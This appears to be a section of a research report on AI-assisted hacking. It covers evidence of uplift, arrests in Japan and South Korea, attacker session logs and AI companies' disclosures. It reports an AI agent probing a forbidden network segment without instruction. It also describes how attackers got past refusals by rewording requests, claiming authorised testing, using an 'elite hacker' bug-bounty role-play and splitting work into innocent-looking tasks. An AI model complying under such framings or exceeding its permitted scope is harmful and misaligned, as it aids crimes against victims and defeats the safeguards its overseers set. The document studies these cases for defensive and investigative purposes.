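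This may explain how the FortiGate campaign succeeded at about the time RAND's participants were getting no significant benefit from AI. Everyone in a trial gets the same challenges and can't swap a hard one for an easier one. The FortiGate attacker could abandon hard targets for easier ones as often as they liked. Even if a tool hardly improves an attacker's chance against any given target, they can still end up with hundreds of victims if it lets them try thousands of targets.

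Some of the increase may not be deliberate. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, people with AI took 505 actions against systems they had no permission to attack, compared with 8 for those without it. In one case, the AI agent found a forbidden part of the network and began testing it without further instruction.

There is much less evidence that AI lets novices beat better defences. The FortiGate attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest attacks. A Chinese-speaking operator in Talos's collection used an agent that performed more than 4,200 actions over two sessions. The operator obtained recordings from live-camera services but failed to take over a server with a more advanced exploit. RAND's trial suggests a similar limit for the models of 2025.

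The results for agents in 2026 suggest that this is changing. The intruder who breached at least 14 companies had an agent that wrote code to exploit flaws in exposed services, which goes beyond guessing passwords, although those companies may not have been well defended. A novice who wants to get into one particular well-defended company isn't helped by trying more targets and depends almost entirely on how good the model is.

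## Arrests and prosecutions of AI-assisted hackers

Published accounts report no arrest of the FortiGate attacker or of the man who left his résumé in his own logs. Police in Japan and South Korea have arrested other people who allegedly used AI to commit computer crimes. These cases give some idea of whether AI-assisted offenders get caught in new ways or through the same kinds of evidence as Kivimäki and Ulbricht.

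Most of the details are police allegations, which reporters often got from unnamed investigators. The details come from five investigations in two countries, and police elsewhere may well have made similar arrests.

### The Seoul data thefts

On 26 October 2026, the Seoul Metropolitan Police Agency said it suspected seven people of stealing 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations between September 2025 and early October 2026. Police suspect the group used AI tools to break into 60 of these organisations, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). Police said they had never before arrested a suspect in South Korea for large-scale hacking with generative AI.

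박 (2026), in *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미*, breaks down most of the 8.2 million stolen records for the news site ZDNet Korea. Three insurance sellers lost 3.22 million records, three funeral-service companies lost 1.43 million, 21 golf courses lost 1.2 million and 12 private academies lost 990,000. The six insurance and funeral-service companies therefore account for more than half of the stolen records, and a typical victim lost far fewer than the total might suggest. Some of the academies' records contained sensitive information about children.

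The group then threatened to publish the data, playing on the victims' fear of bad publicity and regulatory fines. It demanded a total of 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 organisations, an average of around $7,200 each. Only one organisation paid, and the amount was 300,000 won (roughly $230).

### The change of pace

The alleged ringleader, a 32-year-old man, began with an ordinary tool for finding weaknesses in websites. At the end of August 2026, he added an AI coding agent and Artex, an open-source system that automates the mock break-ins companies usually hire specialists to perform. Attackers reportedly also used Artex against several large Korean banks that October, during a wave of suspected AI-driven attacks that had reached 16 financial firms by mid-month (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

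何 (2026), in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*, reports that the 60 AI-assisted break-ins took place in the 44 days from 31 August to 13 October. If the total was 90, the other 30 were spread over the previous 12 months:

- Before: 30 victims ÷ 12 months = 2.5 a month
- After: 60 victims ÷ 44 days × 30 days ≈ 41 a month

The pace therefore rose about 16-fold. This case comes closer than most field cases to measuring capability uplift, because the same man worked with and without AI within 14 months.

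The ratio is approximate. Police said "more than 90" organisations, and if the true figure was 95, the earlier pace was 2.9 a month and the ratio about 14. His pace could also have risen during the first year, which wouldn't show in that year's average. If he had already reached five victims a month by the summer, AI would have multiplied his pace by eight. He had a year of practice by then, and some of the increase may have come from experience or longer hours. But practice alone is unlikely to explain a jump this large that coincided with a change of tools.

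He may also have become less selective about his targets, which, according to 박, multiplied indiscriminately once he was using AI in earnest. As with the FortiGate attacker, being less selective would by itself bring in victims faster. This may partly explain why the increase is so much larger than the 2.7-fold increase Yu and colleagues measured among testers who all had to attack the same network.

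The 16-fold figure is for the number of victims, and other measures of harm may have grown less. The published breakdown doesn't separate the records stolen before the end of August from those stolen afterwards. If the insurance sellers were early victims, most of the data might have been stolen before he first used an AI agent. The group earned almost nothing in either period.

### The suspect's training

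Several headlines presented the case as proof that anyone can now hack. *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취* (유, 2026) described a man who had not majored in information technology and had taught himself hacking and AI. This description is accurate, if incomplete. His degree was in arts and sports, and he told investigators he had learned from YouTube videos and blogs.

However, he had worked at a security company from 2019 to 2022, carrying out mock attacks. That experience is more relevant than a computing degree, which may involve no hacking. He had also allegedly broken into about 30 organisations before he adopted the AI tools. So he doesn't count as a novice attacker for those 30, and probably doesn't for most of the other 60.

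Without AI, he probably could not have broken into 60 organisations in six weeks by himself. The Seoul police made roughly this point when they said that attacks on such a scale used to require a whole hacking group. They also said that AI is lowering the barrier to entry for cybercrime. That may be true, but this case is weak evidence for it because the suspect already had some experience. It is better evidence that one moderately experienced person can now do the work of several.

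### How police reached him

The investigation began in June 2026, when one victim complained to the police. Police combined this complaint with similar ones from other regions into one case, and arrested five alleged accomplices between July and September. Antipov (2026) writes in *8,2 млн записей, 90 организаций, 1 бывший пентестер* that the accomplices had phoned employees of the victim organisations and sent threats.

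In early October, police caught a man in his twenties who had allegedly directed the crimes over Telegram, a messaging app. They then identified the alleged ringleader from what 박 calls hacking records and Antipov calls server logs, and arrested him on 15 October. He went into custody two days later, and police sent his case to prosecutors on 23 October. The other six suspects are not in custody.

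Police started with the people who made the phone calls and reached the hacker last. This division of labour seems to have given him some protection, since police had to go through six other people first, but it also created the trail. Extortion requires contact with the victim, unlike a break-in, so the people who make that contact are exposed in a way that the hacker isn't. By September, AI agents had taken over much of the technical work, but other people were still making the threats.

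It isn't clear what in the records identified him. They may have included session logs from his coding agent, or only the connection logs that any server keeps. Neither account mentions data from an AI company. Police used a generative AI system on their internal network to help analyse the evidence.

Perhaps the most worrying part of the case is that he adopted the AI agents after police had already received the first complaint and begun arresting accomplices. Police say he added 60 victims in the 44 days that followed, compared with about four at his earlier pace. The investigation was fairly quick, taking four months from the first complaint to his arrest, but two-thirds of the victims came in the last six weeks.

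By the time of the announcement, only 15 of those roughly 90 victims had reported a theft, which happens to match the one in six that Eoyang and colleagues assumed for American victims of cybercrime. The charges initially cover the roughly 900,000 records taken from those 15, or about 11% of the total. If police had known only about the victims who reported, the ring would have looked much smaller than it was.

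### Japan's earlier arrests

In Japan's first known case, Tokyo police arrested a 25-year-old unemployed man on 27 May 2024 on suspicion of creating a computer virus, which is itself an offence there. The Star's *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024) describes a program designed to encrypt a victim's data and demand cryptocurrency. Investigators believed he had combined answers from several AI systems in March 2023, using a home computer and a smartphone. He is the suspect who most resembles a beginner relying on AI, but nobody is known to have used the program, so the case provides little evidence of how capable AI could have made him.

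In February 2025, police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 for allegedly opening phone lines fraudulently with Rakuten Mobile, a Japanese phone company. According to The Japan Times (2025), the oldest led development of a program that automatically logged into customers' accounts and signed up for new lines. The boys had allegedly bought the logins from someone they met on Telegram. They resold more than 1,000 lines and made about $50,000 in cryptocurrency.

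News reports differ on how much AI contributed. The Peninsula's *Japanese teens arrested for using AI to create illegal phone contracts* (2025) says the boys used ChatGPT to develop the program, while Automaton's *School students arrested in Japan for using ChatGPT* says they used it to make the scheme more efficient. Either way, the scheme depended on stolen passwords that the boys bought. Automaton reports around two billion Rakuten Mobile logins, many times the population of Japan, so the boys had probably bought a general collection of leaked passwords and tested which ones worked.

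One of the boys reportedly said he wanted to attract attention on social media by committing a sophisticated crime, an aim that is hard to reconcile with staying unidentified.

In December 2025, Tokyo police served an arrest warrant on a 17-year-old over an attack on Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafes. Adnkronos' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that he allegedly took about 7.25 million membership records with a program he created using ChatGPT. He admitted the charges and told investigators that finding vulnerabilities was fun.

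The attack took place from 18 to 20 January, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Tokyo Police Arrest 17-Year-Old in Kaikatsu Club App Breach*. The program sent about 7.24 million commands to the company's servers, roughly one for each member's record it obtained. Spread evenly over three full days, that is about 28 commands a second. A simple program that repeats a request can easily run that fast, and programmers were writing such programs long before ChatGPT. Finding a weakness that let the requests through was harder, and the suspect seems to have enjoyed doing that himself.

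### The Bandai Channel case

Tokyo police arrested a 15-year-old boy on 6 July 2026 for allegedly attacking Bandai Channel, an animation streaming service, on 4 November 2025. Tuoi Tre News' *Japanese boy arrested for booting users off streaming service* (2026) reports that he cancelled 46,812 customers' accounts between 5:00 pm and 8:46 pm, or about 200 a minute, and that the company had to suspend the service.

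The boy had been programming since he was about nine or ten. He found the flaw by analysing the data that passed between the service and its users. According to most reports, he then created the malicious program with ChatGPT, and The Record's *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service* specifies that the program automated the attack. AI had a smaller role in his own account, as reported by Hiru News. He said he wrote the account-cancelling code himself, found it too slow and asked ChatGPT, then finished it in another programming language.

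The teenager may have exaggerated his own share of the work, but his statement fits his long experience of programming. If it is accurate, AI made the attack faster, but he could have carried it out without AI. Speed still mattered because the company was trying to stop him during the attack. A program running at a tenth of the speed would have cancelled fewer than 5,000 accounts in the same time.

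The company blocked his connection, but he kept the attack going by changing his IP address about 30 times, or once every seven or eight minutes on average. The company reported the attack to police that November, and they identified him from communication records despite the address changes. He admitted the allegation and said he had no grudge against the company.

### The cases compared

The table shows what police or the press have disclosed about each case. If a case has a range of offence dates, the delay runs from the date stated.

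| Case | Prior skill | What AI did | Harm alleged | Time from offence to arrest | What identified the suspect | Legal step reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus maker, Japan, aged 25 | Not disclosed | Gave answers that he combined into ransomware | No attack reported | About 14 months | Not disclosed | Arrested May 2024 |
| Rakuten Mobile, Japan, three boys aged 14–16 | One could lead the development of a program | Helped to write the program or make it more efficient | More than 1,000 phone lines; about $50,000 in proceeds | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Arrested February 2025; admitted the allegations |
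| Kaikatsu Club, Japan, aged 17 | Looked for vulnerabilities for fun | Helped to write the program that extracted data | About 7.25 million membership records | About 10½ months | Not disclosed; already arrested in another case | Arrest warrant December 2025; admitted the charges |
| Bandai Channel, Japan, aged 15 | Several years of programming | Made his program faster, by his account | 46,812 accounts cancelled; service suspended | 8 months | Communication records | Arrested July 2026; admitted the allegation |
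| Seoul ring, South Korea, leader aged 32 | Three years of professional mock attacks | Helped to break into 60 organisations | 8.2 million records from about 90 organisations | 13 months from the first theft; 45 days from adopting AI agents | Arrests of accomplices, then hacking records | Leader in custody, sent to prosecutors October 2026 |

Only the last two rows give any explanation of how police found the suspect, and both involve familiar kinds of evidence. Investigators in the Vastaamo case also relied on connection logs, and accomplices helped bring down Silk Road. No AI company's records appear as the source of the first lead in any of the five cases.

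AI records may still have mattered later. The police accounts often describe what the suspects did with ChatGPT, which investigators could have learned from confessions, seized computers or OpenAI. Once police have a suspect, a chat asking for help with a malicious program could be strong evidence of intent. It is much less useful for finding a suspect, unless somebody already knows which chat to look for.

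Police had first arrested two of the teenagers on other allegations. Digital Watch's *Japanese high-schooler suspected of hacking net-cafe chain using AI* reports that police had arrested the Kaikatsu Club suspect a month earlier over alleged credit-card misuse. They had arrested the Bandai Channel suspect in June for allegedly getting into another person's account. Police may have found traces of the larger attack on a device they seized in the smaller case, or they may have suspected the boys of the larger attack all along and made the first arrest on a charge that was easier to prove.

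If police investigated the smaller case first, these suspects were exposed partly because they kept offending. Someone who breaks into a company in January and misuses a credit card later in the year gives police two chances to catch them, and AI assistance with the first crime does not hide the second. A person who commits one AI-assisted attack and then stops would be harder to find, and may be missing from the table for that reason.

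### Why few of the suspects look like novices

The Seoul suspect had been a professional, the 15-year-old had years of practice, and the Rakuten Mobile group had a member who could run a small software project. None of these three cases clearly involves someone who could not have attacked without AI, and too few details are available about the other two to tell. Press coverage of the arrests has tended to emphasise how young or unqualified the suspects were, but age is a particularly poor guide to skill, since some teenagers program better than most adults.

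Novices are therefore mostly absent from the arrests that make the news as AI crimes, so we can't use those arrests to judge whether novices have worse operational security than other people. The table also leaves out offenders who weren't caught. In South Korea these are the majority, as police solved only 22.8% of hacking cases from 2020 to 2025, according to 서울신문's *한 해 3500건 발생해도, 해킹 검거율 고작 23%* (2026).

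Novices may not appear in the arrest records yet because too little time has passed. In the Japanese cases, arrests came 8 to 14 months after the crimes. The intruder who typed "recon this" was active in June 2026, and if police took as long over him, they would arrest him between February and August 2027. The typical delay is probably longer than the table shows, because investigations that will take two or three years haven't produced an arrest yet. Most of the crimes in the table also date from when AI meant a chatbot that helped with a program, and only the Seoul suspect is known to have used agents that carried out attacks.

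### How much harm came before the arrest

In the two Japanese hacking cases with known dates, the damage was over within hours or days. Even if police had cut their investigations from months to a week, Bandai Channel's customers would still have lost their accounts. An arrest protects the victims of a single fast attack only if police make it before the attack, as they may have done with the virus maker. A later arrest can prevent only further crimes by the same person.

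The Seoul case is different because the attacks went on for 13 months. If police had arrested the ringleader by the end of August, less than three months after the first complaint, he could not have carried out any of the 60 AI-assisted break-ins. A two-week delay in arresting him would have added about one victim at his earlier pace and 19 at his later pace.

As far as police have reported, none of the suspects made much money from these crimes. The most profitable case was the Rakuten Mobile scheme, in which the boys had something they could resell. The Seoul group stole the data of millions of people but collected only about $230. AI agents had made the break-ins easier, but the group still had to persuade companies to pay, and almost all of them ignored it. Police are still checking whether the suspects posted the data on the dark web or used it in other crimes.

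## Records that AI tools leave on attackers' servers

Police in Seoul and Tokyo found two of their suspects through accomplices and connection records. Security researchers studying attackers still at large have sometimes had more revealing evidence, because AI agents log their work. These session logs can hold months of requests in an attacker's own words, and several attackers have left theirs where outsiders could read them.

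### How a log reaches a stranger

An agent such as Claude Code runs on a particular machine, even though the language model behind it usually runs on an AI company's computers. Cisco Talos points out that such programs leave a prompt log on that machine. The folders that hold the log can also contain the agent's commands, the results and any reports it wrote. They may also contain memory files, which are notes the agent saves for later sessions.

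Many attackers run the agent on a rented or hijacked server, so their victims see the server's IP address instead of the attacker's. But the agent also saves its files on that server, leaving a detailed record of what the attacker did.

Someone else then obtains the files. The owner of a hijacked server may notice the intruder and copy everything, as happened to the man who typed "recon this". Researchers may find a folder that the attacker left open to the internet, as Amazon's analysts did with the FortiGate attacker. Some attackers also direct their agents from a web page, or control panel, and forget to password-protect it. In *Inside Cairn*, Snorre (2026) searched commercial indexes of internet-connected machines on behalf of the security company NorForge and found more than 20 open panels that probably belonged to criminals.

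### What session logs add to ordinary server logs

An ordinary server log doesn't show why someone connected, and the IP address in it may lead only to another hijacked machine. Police investigating the October 2026 attacks on Korean banks had found 28 IP addresses by 8 October. The attacker had used most of them to hide where the attacks came from, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026).

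A session log can directly show an attacker's purpose. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a session in which the "recon this" attacker asked Claude to estimate how much ransom his stolen data might bring. Claude ranked the companies by dollar value in a report titled "Goldmine".

Across more than 1,000 sessions, Claude refused the attacker's requests nine times and Codex refused once. He had presented everything as an authorised security test, and when an agent refused, he put the request in milder words and stressed the authorisation more. Help Net Security reports that most of the refusals came when he asked how to make money from the data. He eventually got a list of options that included extortion, selling the data and stealing funds directly.

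Honest testers also reword refused requests, so rewording doesn't prove guilt. OALABS researchers ran into several refusals while using Claude to build a tool for reading these logs. They also remark that often the only difference between a legitimate test and a ransomware attack is who pays for the report. Snorre found many apparently legitimate tests among the open panels. An investigator who reads such a log therefore still has to check whether the targets had agreed to the test. A request for the ransom value of a client's data is much harder to explain as honest work.

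Prompts also reveal the user's language and give some idea of their skill. In Cairn, the system behind the open panels, a user sets a starting point and a goal. The agents post each fact they discover to a shared board and choose their next step from what is there. A human can add hints to the board, and investigators can examine any hints separately to judge how much of the attack came from the person.

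Logs may also contain personal requests, because people who use an agent all day for hacking may also ask it about a job application or a problem with their own computer. These requests may include a name or home address, which an attacker would have no reason to give while breaking into a company.

### Two users of one installation

The hijacked server in the June 2026 case belonged to a friend of the researchers at OALABS. When the researchers examined the attacker's directory, the file dates showed that someone had been using that copy of Claude for months before the break-in. It still contained the previous user's projects, which had nothing to do with hacking.

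The researchers had Claude write a program, ASF Triage, to help them analyse the sessions. Once they had put the sessions in order of time, they could reconstruct what had happened:

1. For months, a software developer used Claude on a server at the hosting company Hetzner, for website design and other harmless projects.
2. On 2 February 2026, the attacker broke into the developer's server.
3. On 16 February, he copied the entire server to a machine he controlled at Vultr, another hosting company.

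The attacker used Claude to carry out the break-in, so the researchers could date it from the session logs. The logs also indicate that he and the developer used the same installation.

Dates can therefore separate many of the sessions. Those from before 2 February are almost certainly the developer's, and those that exist only in the copy made on 16 February should be the attacker's. Both people could have been using the original server during the two weeks in between, so an investigator would have to sort those sessions by content. A session about a website's layout probably belongs to the developer and one about stolen passwords to the attacker, but some requests could have come from either.

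The shared history also makes the refusal rate uncertain. OALABS gives "more than 1,000" both as the number of sessions it collected and as the number the attacker ran. If the collected total includes the developer's old sessions, the attacker ran fewer, and the agents refused him somewhat more often than the figures suggest. If he ran only 500, for example, ten refusals would be one in 50 sessions instead of one in 100.

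### How firmly the log points to the man in Addis Ababa

The résumé in the logs contained a full name, so its owner is easy to find, but it is harder to be sure that this person was the attacker. Besides the résumé and the home IP address, the researchers had corroborating evidence that Help Net Security doesn't describe.

Both clues that Help Net Security describes would also fit the developer. Software developers apply for jobs and have LinkedIn profiles. The home IP address came up while the user was checking whether someone had broken into one of his machines, and someone had broken into the developer's machine.

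Content alone can mislead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the developer left 200 sessions and asked for résumé help in one in 100, while the attacker left 800 and asked for it in one in 1,000. We would expect two résumé sessions from the developer and 0.8 from the attacker. An undated résumé session would then have a 71% chance of being the developer's, even though the attacker ran four-fifths of all the sessions.

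A match between the city on the résumé and the location of the IP address also wouldn't help much. It would suggest that both came from one person, but a match would be just as likely if that person were the developer.

The dates of the two sessions would be much better evidence. If both took place in the copied installation after 16 February, the developer is very unlikely to have typed them. Help Net Security gives no dates for them. But the researchers themselves worked out that the installation had two users, and they presumably checked this before attributing the résumé to one user. Their identification is probably right, though police would still want independent evidence, such as a connection from the home address to the attacker's machine at Vultr.

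Each of the other stolen Claude installations in the attacker's directory may hold another innocent person's projects, errands and contact details. An investigator who searched all the files for names could end up with a list of the attacker's victims. In this case, the attacker had already taken over the developer's server, and a careless reading of the logs could also have made the developer a suspect.

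### The attacks on Korean banks

In the attacks on Korean banks, the log links the writer more closely to the hacking but is less reliable evidence of who the writer was. The attacks came to light on 30 September 2026. Within a week, they had reportedly exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). Shinhan Bank and Yegaram Savings Bank accounted for about 65,000 of those people.

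The security company CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) describes how CrowdStrike's researchers found the logs. They traced the attacks to one IP address, which hosted Artex, the same open-source attack system that the Seoul suspect allegedly used. An open folder there contained a file of Chinese-language instructions for Claude Code. The file included a second address, in Hong Kong, where more open folders held Claude Code session histories, memory files and settings for Artex.

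The attacker made some effort to hide by using a series of IP addresses, but left the agent's files readable to anyone who found the server.

In one session, the user asked for a résumé for a security researcher. The request included results from the hacking, a Telegram account, an age of 26, an educational background and a location in Maoming, a city in China's Guangdong province, according to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026). Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) reports that the user also asked where people usually sell stolen Korean data. Claude Code, Anthropic's program, saved the sessions locally even though at least some of them ran on models from Zhipu AI and xAI.

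Such a log identifies an attacker only if the person who typed the requests is the attacker and the personal details are true of a real person. The evidence for the first condition is fairly strong here, because the résumé described the hacking and the targets in the logs overlap with the institutions named in earlier news reports. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) summarises BleepingComputer's reporting that this overlap was enough to connect the logs to the attacks with high confidence.

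The second link is weaker because the details conflict. Lee reports that the user first entered a September 2007 birth date, which would make the person 19, and later gave an age of 26. The user may have been a 19-year-old trying to look more experienced, or someone inventing a person, borrowing an identity or helping a friend.

If the details are true, they greatly narrow the search. Maoming has roughly six million people. If one in 100 is 26, that leaves about 60,000, of whom probably a few hundred at most attended the particular university. But if the birth date is right and the age is wrong, this search would exclude the attacker and leave only innocent people.

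The Telegram account may be more reliable, because a job seeker needs employers to be able to reply. According to The Straits Times, CrowdStrike had also seen the username in research into weaknesses in a Telegram-based marketplace and in a suspected attack on a Chinese payment platform. The username helps connect several operations, but it doesn't establish the person's legal name. A Reuters reporter called a phone number from the company's report, and the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter, which he might have said whether or not he was involved.

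The company wrote that the details likely belonged to the attacker but could not definitively identify anyone. It expressed "moderate confidence" only in the weaker claim that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. It cited the use of a Chinese-made tool and prompts written in Chinese.

*CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the authorities had not identified or charged anyone by 8 October. Police were still considering both an individual and an organised group as possible culprits. The seven suspects Seoul police announced on 26 October belong to the separate investigation involving hospitals, academies and other businesses. Artex was used in both cases, but this is weak evidence of a connection because anyone could download it.

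The résumé may not explain all of that autumn's attacks on Korean financial firms, either. Coker notes that CrowdStrike said the total number of affected organisations was unconfirmed. Other people with the same tool may have carried out some of the attacks.

### Mexico, the Gemini fraud and the open control panels

In other cases, researchers recovered much about the attacks but very little about the attacker. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) draws on files from a server in the United States that an attacker used to attack Mexican government bodies. The logs show that the intrusions began on 27 December 2025. Writing in Spanish, the attacker told Claude to act as an elite hacker in a bug bounty programme, in which organisations pay outsiders to report security flaws. Claude refused at first but complied after the attacker changed the scenario several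 times.

The attacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, apparently including records of births, marriages and deaths. The server also held database passwords for a regional water system. Oasis Security attributes the intrusions to one person but gives no name or location. Spanish is a weak clue to the attacker's identity because around half a billion people speak it, and the server's location adds little because people can rent American servers from almost anywhere.

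Security Boulevard's *Jailbroken Gemini AI Model Supercharged Russian-Speaker's Fraud Campaign* reports on Trend Micro's research into a fraud campaign aimed at followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory. Trend Micro, a security company, had found the campaign's servers. The operator, who is known by a nickname, had worked mostly by hand since 2021 and began relying on AI in September 2025. He used stolen API keys to access Gemini, which wrote posts in the voice of an American veteran for a Telegram channel that at one point had more than 17,000 followers. Gemini also helped him guess the passwords of 29 WordPress accounts, most of them belonging to small businesses.

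Trend Micro called the attacker "low-skilled". He wrote his prompts in Russian, even though his victims read English. In one conversation, he asked how professional call centres defraud people in North America. Security Boulevard does not give his legal name, but his nickname could be more useful to investigators than his language, because they can search for it in older accounts, as they did with Ulbricht's "altoid".

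In October 2026, Reuters reported that one operator's agents had attacked more than 1,200 websites since 25 September and broken into sites belonging to over 100 companies. Most of the targets were online shops, according to EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026), and Reuters couldn't determine whether the operator had stolen any data. The figures imply a success rate of about 8%, roughly ten times the rate of the two operators in the Talos study who got into fewer than 1% of their targets. Because the methods and targets were different, the comparison can't show how much the agents had improved.

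Snorre describes what appears to be the same campaign from the open Cairn panels. A Chinese-language cluster had 14 panels and more than 1,100 attack projects, aimed mostly at organisations in the United States, Japan and Australia. One task included a list of shopping sites that software had already confirmed could take an order. The operator seems to have fed many such tasks to the agents automatically, which would leave less personal writing in the record.

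More than one person may have run the 14 panels. Snorre grouped them because they contained information linking them, and refers to the operators as a group. Shared targets and instructions can link panels to the same operation, but they don't show how many people run it. Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* that at least three separate attackers were misusing Cairn.

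The open panels also endangered the victims by displaying passwords, API keys and unfixed weaknesses. One task included the login for the server where the attacker kept stolen data. Anyone who found a panel before the researchers did could have used this information.

Snorre saw no obvious sign of government hackers, but may have been too generous in assuming that they would know how to secure a control panel. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes an operator linked to China who ran 66 AI-driven operations against government and industry targets over 16 days and reached 48 systems, all from a single exposed server. A link to China doesn't show that a government employed the operator, but the choice of targets suggests that this may not have been ordinary crime.

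### How many records led to a name

The table counts each exposed operation once. It leaves out the Talos collection, which covers many people.

| Operation | Most specific clues to the person | What researchers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins at 14 or more companies | Full name, LinkedIn profile, home IP address | A named person, probably the attacker |
| Korean banks | Telegram account, phone number, stated age and city | A profile with conflicting details |
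| Mexican government bodies | Spanish prompts | A profile |
| Gemini-assisted fraud | Nickname, Russian prompts | A profile |
| More than 100 companies' websites | Chinese-language instructions | A profile |
| FortiGate firewalls | Russian language, estimated skill | A profile |
| Governments and industry in Asia | A link to China | A profile |

One of the seven records led researchers to a named person, and the other six led only to a profile. The name is the researchers' conclusion, not a court's. No arrests had been publicly reported for any of the seven operations when the researchers published their findings.

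These seven cases give only a rough idea of how often an exposed log leads to a name. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to nearly 60%. They are unlikely to be random, because a case is more likely to be reported if the hacker revealed something identifying, such as a résumé pasted into a chatbot. But researchers sometimes withhold a name and pass it to the police, so the public record may undercount successful identifications.

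The table can't show how often attackers expose their logs, because it includes only attackers who did. Snorre found that even among the control panels for AI hacking tools that are visible on the internet, most required a login. Some of those panels may belong to honest testers, and such a search would miss attackers whose panels aren't visible.

The two most identifying records both contained a résumé, one of the few documents that routinely list a person's education, location and contact details together. Neither user needed to share these details to carry out the attacks. An attacker who relies on an agent for more everyday tasks is more likely to leave personal details in the same folder as records of the break-ins.

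## What AI companies can see and give to investigators

Wiping a server removes an agent's log from that machine, but if the model runs on an AI company's computers, the company has received the prompts too. It also has information that the log may lack, such as the email address and payment method usually needed to open a paid account, and the IP address of each connection.

A company can also look for links between accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account whose owner signed up with a randomly generated email address. Anthropic traced the owner's logins to proxies, or relay servers, that a group of banned accounts had also used.

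### Two students in Changsha

The same report shows how personal this information can get. It describes GTG-10007, Anthropic's name for a group of Chinese-speaking hackers who probably lived in Changsha, in China's Hunan province. The group used Claude to target about fifty organisations. It took bulk data on students from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

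Anthropic identified two members as undergraduates studying computer and communication engineering at a university in Hunan. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. The internship suggests that this student was not a complete beginner.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned this. It doesn't offer Claude in China, so the students probably used accounts with false details or someone else's account. The personal information therefore more likely came from what they typed than from account details. One of them may have used Claude to prepare for the interview, though this is a guess. That would be much the same mistake as the "recon this" attacker made by leaving a résumé in the logs.

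Anthropic banned the group's accounts and added monitoring for related activity. It does not name either student or mention any arrest. The group's hands-on intrusions were all against organisations in China, so Chinese police might have a reason to act if they received the information.

### From a flag to an arrest

*'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) follows one case from an automated flag to a criminal charge. On 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages and passed them to human reviewers because of their severity. The reviewers told the police, and deputies arrested her at home. Court records show a felony charge dated 30 September, four days after the first message.

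林 and 杨 (2026) report in *惊动FBI！韩国男子对AI扬言“炸Anthropic总部”，韩警方上门排查* that on 24 November, a South Korean man in his forties told Claude he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic gave the chat and his user information to the FBI, which alerted the Korean police. They traced him from his IP address and went to his home on 2 December. They found no explosives, and he said he had lost his temper over Claude's answers. Police had not formally opened a case against him.

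Neither of these people seems to have tried to hide. A hacker who took as little care could presumably be found just as quickly, but the clearest public examples of referrals that led police to someone involve threats of violence.

One reason may be that hacking is harder to flag. A hacking request can look like an honest security test, while a threat to shoot people is alarming by itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who split their work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Anthropic noticed them in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It was highly confident that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored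 group, but it reported no arrest.

Hacking can also go on for weeks before anyone stops it. The attacks on Mexican government bodies lasted about a month. NDTV's *How Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude To Steal 150 GB Of Mexican Data* still called the Claude user "unknown" after researchers had published their findings, though Anthropic may know more about that user than the researchers did.

Anthropic usually requires legal process before it gives user data to investigators, but it makes an exception for emergencies that may cause imminent physical harm or death. Few break-ins pose that risk. Its privacy policy gives it more freedom to share data on its own initiative, including when it believes this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to property. That could cover many hacking cases, so the policies would not necessarily stop Anthropic from reporting a novice who was breaking into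 businesses.

Most enforcement ends with a ban. In January, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous six months. In July, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans for the first half of the year. Most of these users probably had nothing to do with hacking, since Anthropic also bans people for other violations, such as using Claude from an unsupported country. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* reports that OpenAI also banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts over an online influence campaign.

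A ban interrupts an attack and may protect the next victim, but the banned user can come back. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operators of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operators regained access within days, and within weeks they were using new subscriptions under new identities.

### What police can demand

Police can also ask the company for records. OpenAI's policy on government requests (2026) requires American authorities to have a subpoena, court order or equivalent to get account information, and a warrant or equivalent to get prompts and replies. Police in other countries can sometimes use their own legal process. Otherwise they generally have to go through a treaty or another arrangement between governments, which adds a step.

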